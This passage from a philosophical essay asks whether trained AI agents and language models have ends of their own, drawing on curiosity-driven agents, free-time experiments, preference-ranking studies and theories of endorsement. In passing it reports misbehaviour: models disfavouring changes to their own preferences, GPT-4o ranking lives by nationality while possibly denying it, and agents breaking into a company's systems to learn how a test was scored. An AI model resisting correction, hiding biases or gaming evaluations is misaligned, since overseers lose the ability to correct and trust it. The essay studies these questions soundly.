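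| Picking rule | Given: learning progress | Given: a programmed way of choosing sentences | Learned: the model's own proposals, shaped by the given formula |
| Checker | Given: measured positions | The reward function it had learned | Given: Python |
| What the agent changed | Its skills and how often it practised each kind of goal | Its skills, its reward function and its range of goals | Its collection of problems, its way of proposing them and its skill at solving them |

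All three agents adopted goals that no person had specified individually, which counts against the claim that people must give a machine each of its goals. But each agent chose its goals by a standard that originated with its designers. The model in *Absolute Zero* comes closest to revising its standard, because training changes which problems it tends to propose. But the reward that guides this training is a further standard, and the model cannot change it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that future models might also learn how to turn proposals into valid problems, but that learning would need a reward too.

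### Whether the goals belong to the designers

The philosopher Elena Popa thinks this dependence is more than a fact about how engineers happen to work. In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, she argues that any goals an AI system sets itself are sub-goals of the goals people designed it to serve. One of her examples is a program that monitors a user's mental health. It may learn to recognise warning signs that nobody programmed into it and respond by advising the user to seek help. But this advice still serves its designers' aim of improving people's well-being.

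She accepts that such a program has agency in the minimal sense of Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, because it acts by itself and according to a norm. But she says the goal belongs to the people who researched, designed and approved the program, and "does not belong to the AI itself". She contrasts this with animals, whose goals of survival and reproduction we can explain by evolution, and with human adults, who act on goals of their own. She thinks that even if scientists made artificial organisms that could reproduce, the offspring would exist because they suited a research project.

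Popa's main concern is responsibility. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because nobody can fully predict or control what they will do. In one of his examples, a toy robot learns to run around the flat and injures a child. Popa answers that running around may have served the toy's purpose of entertaining the child, but it broke a safety norm that the designers should have built in. Responsibility can therefore lie with the designers and with any institution that approved the toy.

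That seems right, but it does not depend on whose goals the robot had. A man can be responsible when his dog bites a neighbour, even if it did so of its own accord.

Her claim about ownership is harder to defend, because a "sub-goal" can be either a goal that serves someone else's purpose or one that an agent pursues as a means to a further goal. The designers of CURIOUS wanted to study learning, and the arm's practice at stacking cubes served that purpose. That does not mean the arm stacked cubes as a means to their research, since nothing in it represented the research. Similarly, breeders selected sheepdogs for herding because farmers wanted their flocks moved, but a sheepdog that rounds up children in a garden is following its own urge and does nothing for any farmer.

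Popa could reply that a dog, unlike a simulated arm, has urges and can be frustrated. That may be right, but then the arm lacks goals of its own because of its present features rather than because it was designed for a purpose.

### The comparison with human curiosity

People do not choose to find new things interesting either. Colas and colleagues describe novelty, surprise and learning progress as things people seek for their own sake, and they copied the idea into machines for that reason. If a built-in preference for progress means the arm's goals are not its own, a child's goals would seem not to be her own.

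Designers have purposes, while natural selection has none to pass on to a child. This difference matters when we ask who is to blame for what a machine does, but a designer's purposes don't make the machine's goals any less its own. Suppose a programmer meant to write a different rule for choosing goals and typed the one for learning progress by mistake. Nobody would have intended the arm to seek progress, yet its goals would be no more its own than before.

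The comparison fails for an adult, who can judge the pull of quick progress by his other ends. A man improving quickly at a phone game may decide that it wastes his evenings and take up Welsh, where he improves slowly. He can also have reasons to value his curiosity, for instance that it makes him a better teacher. So his curiosity is causally given, but it is neither fixed nor an unjustified starting point. In CURIOUS, the preference for progress is causally given, fixed and an unjustified starting point, because the agent has nothing else to weigh it against. A baby is in much the same position, but she will probably grow out of it.

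In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared how people and language models choose goals when nobody rewards them for choosing well. Players in their game pick one of six potions and then try to find its recipe. Some potions need two ingredients and others four, and some recipes contain clues to others. After a short practice, players choose freely among the potions 144 times, then take a test they do not expect. The 175 human participants got no extra pay or course credit for learning recipes.

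People gradually explored and learned to make different potions, and their approaches varied. Five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played a text version 50 times each. Most either found one recipe and kept using it or did surprisingly badly. Asking models to reason step by step, or to answer as the students in the study might, helped only a little. A later model, GPT-5.4, played the same on-screen version as the people, and Molinaro and colleagues say their conclusions still held.

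They also found little variety between runs of the same model, but this is weaker evidence, because 50 runs of one model are more like one person playing 50 times than like 50 people. The stronger finding is that some models stopped exploring once they had a recipe that worked. None of the five models had a rule for picking goals like the one in CURIOUS, so the experiment doesn't show whether designers could build an agent that explores as people do. It suggests that a model can learn from vast amounts of human writing without picking up much human curiosity.

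## Language models left without a task

CURIOUS had a rule for choosing what to practise, and the model in *Absolute Zero* had a reward for proposing useful problems. An ordinary language model has no such rule when people use it, because it responds to their requests. Several researchers have left such models without a task to see what they would do. If a model kept returning to one pursuit nobody had asked for, that would be some reason to think it had an end of its own.

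### Ten cycles of free time

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave six models a memory for notes and a way to message a human operator. He told them that they had no external task and "can do what you want". Each run lasted ten cycles. At the end of a cycle the model wrote a private note to itself, and the program then restarted it with that note and everything it had written so far. Szeider ran each model three times and sorted the 18 runs into three groups:

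| Model | Carried out projects | Studied its own thinking | Philosophised about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 7 | 4 | 7 |

In one project, o3 worked on a search method that copies how ants follow scent trails. It added a "negative" scent for routes to avoid, worked out some of the mathematics, wrote a program it couldn't run, and found four bugs by tracing through the code. In one run, Gemini predicted what it would do first in the next cycle, got it wrong, and wrote about why. Opus began one run with the puzzle of whether a ship with every plank replaced is still the same ship, then moved on to theories of consciousness.

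However, the models did have something like an assignment. In the prompt, Szeider calls the agent "designed for continuous exploration" and tells it that it must choose what to explore, so a model that explored was following instructions. The prompt also includes the line "You exist in cycles", which obviously invites philosophising. But every model received the same prompt, so it can't explain why GPT-5 built things while Opus philosophised. Szeider attributes such differences mainly to training, which seems right.

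The operator influenced some runs too. He told Gemini that the aim was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate whatever interests it, and Gemini chose emergence as its first topic. After the operator mentioned that he was mortal, Opus wrote at the end of one run that a conversation means more because it is finite.

Three runs per model are also very few. A model that philosophised only half the time would still do so in all three runs in one experiment out of eight. Szeider also set the temperature, which controls how much chance affects each choice of word, between 0 and 0.2. At 0 a model always picks the most likely word, so similar runs may reflect the setting more than a settled end. But Grok ran at 0, and its three runs still fell into three different groups. Molinaro and colleagues report that GPT-5's temperature is fixed at 1. If so, Szeider's setting of 0 had no effect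 on it, and its three projects are slightly stronger evidence of a settled end.

A larger experiment avoids both problems. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) told 20 models that they had some free time. Each model, sampled at a temperature of 1, wrote 20 essays on any topic it chose and had 20 further sessions with a command line and web access. Another model labelled 336 of the 400 essays "contemplative", and the most common themes were memory and attention. In the sessions with tools, the models chose different activities. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

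So what these models do without a task depends heavily on what is available to them. People's choices also depend on what is available, but someone who cares about philosophy would usually make time for some of it even with a computer on the desk. The contemplative essays look more like what a model produces when it can only write than like something it would seek out.

Asen Nachkov, Xi Wang and Luc Van Gool report the same dependence in their paper *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*. They gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, the ability to read and write files, and had it propose a task for itself before each run. Over many runs it proposed writing a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker and several programs that test for perfect squares. These are standard exercises in the material such models learn from. The agent looked around its files only when the prompt encouraged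 it to, and then it often kept rereading the same ones. Sometimes it did not record that it had finished a task and set itself the same one again.

The three researchers say that the goals of such an agent are always constrained by its program or its prompt, even when the prompt is as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment". That is hard to dispute, but a constraint can leave a lot open. A prompt to be creative doesn't dictate writing a leap-year checker, just as Kate's wish for a career didn't dictate surgery. But Kate could say why she chose surgery over other careers, whereas nothing in the agent's behaviour suggests that it compared the leap-year checker with anything. It seems to have picked whatever task was most likely to follow the words "propose a task", and if so, its only standard was what people usually write.

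### Choosing one potion 144 times

Molinaro and colleagues' potion game gives a clearer view of how a model chooses, because it counts the choices. They measured how often players got a recipe right while learning, how many recipes they knew in the surprise test, how often they chose the easier potions with two ingredients, and how often they picked the same potion twice running. They measured variety by entropy:

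$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of a player's choices that went to potion $i$. Someone who always picks the same potion scores 0, someone who divides her choices equally between two scores 0.69, and someone who divides them equally among all six scores 1.79. These are the averages:

| Player | Right while learning | Right in the test | Chose an easy potion | Chose the same potion again | Variety |
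|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 61% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 62% | 53% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 62% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 88% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 63% | 35% | 1.41 |
| GPT-5.4, on screen | 27% | 18% | 93% | 84% | 0.30 |

Researchers trained the model Centaur on the results of psychology experiments so that it would behave like people. It varied its potions more than most of the other models did, but it switched more often than people did and got far fewer recipes right in the test.

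GPT-5 typically learned one easy recipe out of six, enough for 17 per cent in the test, and brewed it over and over. Nobody had offered it anything for success, so the repetition could suggest that it had an end of its own, to see the flask fill. However, the later GPT-5.4 tended to repeat the same potion and ingredients whether or not they worked. Sonnet kept choosing one potion while getting the recipe wrong 93 per cent of the time. In all 50 runs that potion was the first on the list, and the order of the list varied between versions of the game, so Sonnet's consistent preference was for a position on the list rather than for any potion.

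These models may just be continuing a pattern. Each prompt contained the record of earlier rounds, and after forty rounds of the same potion, the obvious thing to write next is that potion again.

Molinaro and colleagues also asked three of the models to reason step by step. GPT-5 then got its recipe right 99 per cent of the time, but it repeated its choice even more often than before, at 98 per cent. Qwen changed more. Its repeats fell from 94 to 69 per cent, and its test score doubled to 38 per cent. When asked to play as a university student taking part for course credit, GPT-5 behaved almost as before, but Gemini, which had been close to the human average, became less like people. It went through the potions in a fixed cycle about ten times, while people did so about twice on average.

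In a second game, players picked a kind of sea animal and filled a net with it, losing their progress if they switched to another. People stuck with their animal longer than was sensible, and GPT-5 did so even more. Sonnet switched once in each of 10 runs and never in the other 30. The order of the options was random this time, so Sonnet can stick to an animal and not just to a place on a list. But we usually say someone has an end when she changes her means to reach it, and Sonnet passed up offers that would have filled more nets.

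### Coherent rankings

One reason to think that models have stable ends comes from a different kind of test. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and each pair came up in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Each outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, which allows for inconsistent answers, and the chance of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

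$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.18, the fraction equals 1, and the model should choose $x$ about 84 per cent of the time.

Such utilities fitted the answers of more capable models better. Mazeika and colleagues also counted cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so in under 1 per cent. When they answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option they ranked highest more than 60 per cent of the time.

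Some of the rankings are disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculate that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny favouring any country if asked directly. Larger models also gave lower rankings to futures in which their own preferences had flipped. The argument for goal preservation predicts this, but Mazeika and colleagues say the result does not show that present models resist changes to their values.

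Other researchers doubt that the rankings mean so much. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that the main findings do not replicate when a model can say it is indifferent. In their own tests of five models on survey questions, they reversed the order of the answers or asked for a number instead of words. These trivial changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked for their preferences. They chose one of these between 48 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

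A model that gives a neutral answer may still have a preference. Developers train models to be even-handed, and a diplomat can say "it depends" while privately favouring one side. The models' forced choices also contain far fewer cycles than guessing would produce. But a simple rule can be enough to produce a coherent ranking. Someone made to rank 500 towns they had never visited might go by how familiar the names sound, and their ranking would be almost perfectly consistent even if they didn't care about any of the towns.

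Wang and colleagues tried to get closer to real preferences by making models carry out whichever option they chose. They tested 20 models, including several from 2026. In one experiment, models could do either a short or a long version of the same task. They chose the short version more often for tedious tasks, such as alphabetizing words, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors, and this difference was larger in more capable models. In another experiment, models chose between questions to answer. Nearly every model most liked a set of questions that the researchers had derived by working backwards from the models' own free writing. Models avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. The size of this effect implies that, other things being equal, they would pick such a question only about one time in seven.

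More capable models again had fewer cycles in their choices between questions. For choices between pieces of professional work, though, the trend almost disappeared when Wang and colleagues excluded models that strongly favoured the first or second option regardless of its content. They think those models should be included, because their choices are inconsistent whatever the cause. That is fair when measuring whether a model's choices are coherent, but the trend may not show that more capable models have clearer preferences about work. They may only be less influenced by the order of the options.

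Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent, meaning that the aims of training do not easily explain them. For example, no developer wants a model that avoids alphabetising, but a model could pick up that aversion from the many people who complain about dull chores online. Wang and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no access to versions of the models from before the later stages of training.

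The rankings matter most for the question of ends if they affect what a model does when nobody is asking it to choose. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. First they had each model rank outcomes, and the rankings were as coherent as Mazeika and colleagues would expect. Then they asked it to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition, and said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if it won. Sometimes the outcome was high on the model's own list and sometimes low. Other models judged the results without knowing which was which:

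| Comparison | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to do well against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance. The next two show that the models could have written better and that the judges would have noticed.

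This is good evidence that a model can rank outcomes without being motivated to bring them about. It is weaker evidence that the models have no ends, because many of the outcomes were lives saved in one country, religion or species rather than another. A decent person who prefers one charity to another would still try equally hard for both. The models wrote worse for harmful causes, so what the sponsor would fund made some difference. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to reject, so the worse writing may have been a mild form of refusal.

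In these experiments, models mostly respond to choices that someone gives them. They consistently choose some things over others, and these preferences differ between models and often become more coherent as models improve. There is much weaker evidence that models go out of their way for the things they choose.

Even if an agent clearly pursued something nobody had assigned, it might not be pursuing it as a final end. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a brief independent investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Nobody had given them that aim, but knowing the scoring would obviously help an agent assigned to do well in a test, so the aim could have been purely instrumental.

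### Whether trained values can be a model's own

Suppose a model has a final end that training put there. In 1971 Frankfurt described two addicts who both crave a drug. One hates the craving and fights it, while the other is glad to have it. Frankfurt thought that only the second man makes the desire his own, because he endorses it, and that it does not matter where the desire came from. If he is right, trained values could be a model's own, provided it considered them and wanted to keep them.

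Some stable preferences could fail this test. GPT-4o's ranking of lives by country might be like the first addict's craving, in that it shows up consistently in the model's choices but the model would reject it on reflection. The ranking would then not be GPT-4o's own.

A value that a model endorses can still be "given" in all three senses. It is still causally given. It remains an unjustified starting point unless the model's other values support it, and it is fixed if the model could not have rejected it. A person who says "I wouldn't want to be any different" may be describing any of these situations.

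Anthropic takes a view of this kind in the constitution for its model Claude, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training. The constitution describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Anthropic hopes Claude will examine these values and come to hold them as its own, and notes that people's characters also come from somewhere. It acknowledges that training on the constitution shapes Claude's endorsement of it, so it does not treat that endorsement as strong evidence that it got things right.

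That concession contains the main objection. A company could train a model to value paperclips, then train it to say, whenever anyone asks, that it has thought this over and is glad. The second round of training seems to add nothing. Gary Watson raised a more general form of this problem against Frankfurt in 1975. He argued that a desire about one's desires is just another desire, and asked why it should have any special authority. It might be as alien to the person as the craving it concerns.

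Defenders of endorsement can reply that upbringing does the same to people. Parents who teach a girl to be honest usually teach her to approve of honesty too. If that disqualified her approval, nobody would have values of their own. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an outside cause is enough to make an endorsement worthless, but it doesn't show that all ways of producing an endorsement are equally good.

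Alfred Mele illustrates this with two philosophers. Ann values her work above everything else. Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things, until her dean has brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values while she sleeps. Beth now endorses her devotion to philosophy as sincerely as Ann does. Most people feel that Beth's devotion is less her own, and Mele concludes that an agent's history matters to whether its values are its own. A defender of Frankfurt might answer that the dean wronged Beth by taking away her old values. A new model has no earlier life for training to override, so in this respect it is more like a child than like Beth.

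Even so, training gives developers more control than most parents have. Children hear other views from friends, books and strangers, and many of them reject some of what their parents taught. A developer can test a model, find that it objects to one of its values, and train it further until it stops objecting. The model's approval is then weak evidence that it shares the value, because the training would have removed any objection. The comparison with upbringing works best for a model whose developers left it some room to disagree. A model without that room is more like a child raised in a strict cult, and people do doubt whether such a child's approval of the cult is really her own.

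Frankfurt later argued that the regress can stop when a person is satisfied with a desire, meaning that she has no interest in changing it. The paperclip maximiser easily meets that condition, but its satisfaction shows little because it has no other values by which to judge its goal. Endorsing a value on reflection requires other values that could have counted against it. Language models learn from people who disagree about a great deal, so they may be better placed to reflect on their values than a machine with a single goal.

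### Telling endorsement from imitation

A model's statement that it endorses its values is weak evidence that it does, because its training text includes many people explaining why they endorse theirs. Szeider's experiment incidentally showed how much a model's account of itself can depend on the text in front of it. After the ten cycles, he asked the models to rate their own experience from 1, for none at all, to 10, for an inner life as rich as a person's. He also had one model take over another's history and rate it as its own. Grok rated itself 1 after each of its own runs, but gave an average rating of 9.3 when it took over Claude Sonnet's.

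A better test would separate the influence of reasons for a value from the influence of its popularity. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes a procedure that could be adapted for this. The researchers tell a model that two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, are worth exactly the same, but that people prefer, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The model then chooses between a safe sum in Tenits and a lottery that pays 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal chances. The lottery always pays 10 coins, so a model that takes 9 safe Tenits gives up a coin to follow a preference it has been given no reason for. To test endorsement, one could tell a model that most people, or most AI systems, are glad to hold some arbitrary value, and see whether it becomes glad too. One could then give it good arguments against a value it already professes. If popularity changes its attitude and arguments don't,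 it is probably imitating.

Developers could also train two copies of a model in the same way, one to value honesty and the other to value something pointless, such as sentences with an even number of words. The training would include no text about endorsing those values. If both copies went on to defend their values with equal conviction, we would learn little more than that the training had worked. It would be more impressive if the second model noticed its habit, found no support for it in its other values, and said it would rather not have the habit. Even then, the model might have learned from people that pointless habits are embarrassing, though most people learn this from others too.

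The model would also have to act on its conclusion. If someone says he has given up gambling but bets as much as before, we learn little about his ends from what he says. A model can reject one of its values during a conversation and give sensible reasons, but its weights don't change, so it starts the next conversation with the value it rejected. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool's agent had the same problem on a small scale. It changed its tasks when a user asked for something new, but it didn't write the request down and soon lost it. Present models can therefore criticise their standards more easily than they can revise them. Lasting revision usually requires a developer to retrain the model, or a memory that the model uses to keep to its decisions.

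Researchers could also look inside the model. Mazeika and colleagues could predict many of a model's rankings from its internal activity, which suggests that it represents something like utilities. To find out whether a value affects the model's reasoning and behaviour, researchers would have to alter that activity and see what else changed. If a model endorses honesty because of its other values, weakening its concern for the people it talks to should weaken its case for honesty and make it lie more readily. If it only recites a defence of honesty, the defence might stay the same while its behaviour changed.

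These tests allow for a value to be both imitated and endorsed. A small child says "thank you" because her parents do, and sees the point of it years later. One sign that she sees it is that she thanks someone in a situation her parents never showed her, or decides that a particular favour deserved no thanks. A model would likewise need to apply its values, or judge that they don't apply, in cases where its training data gave it nothing to copy. Such cases are hard to find because models are trained on so much text.
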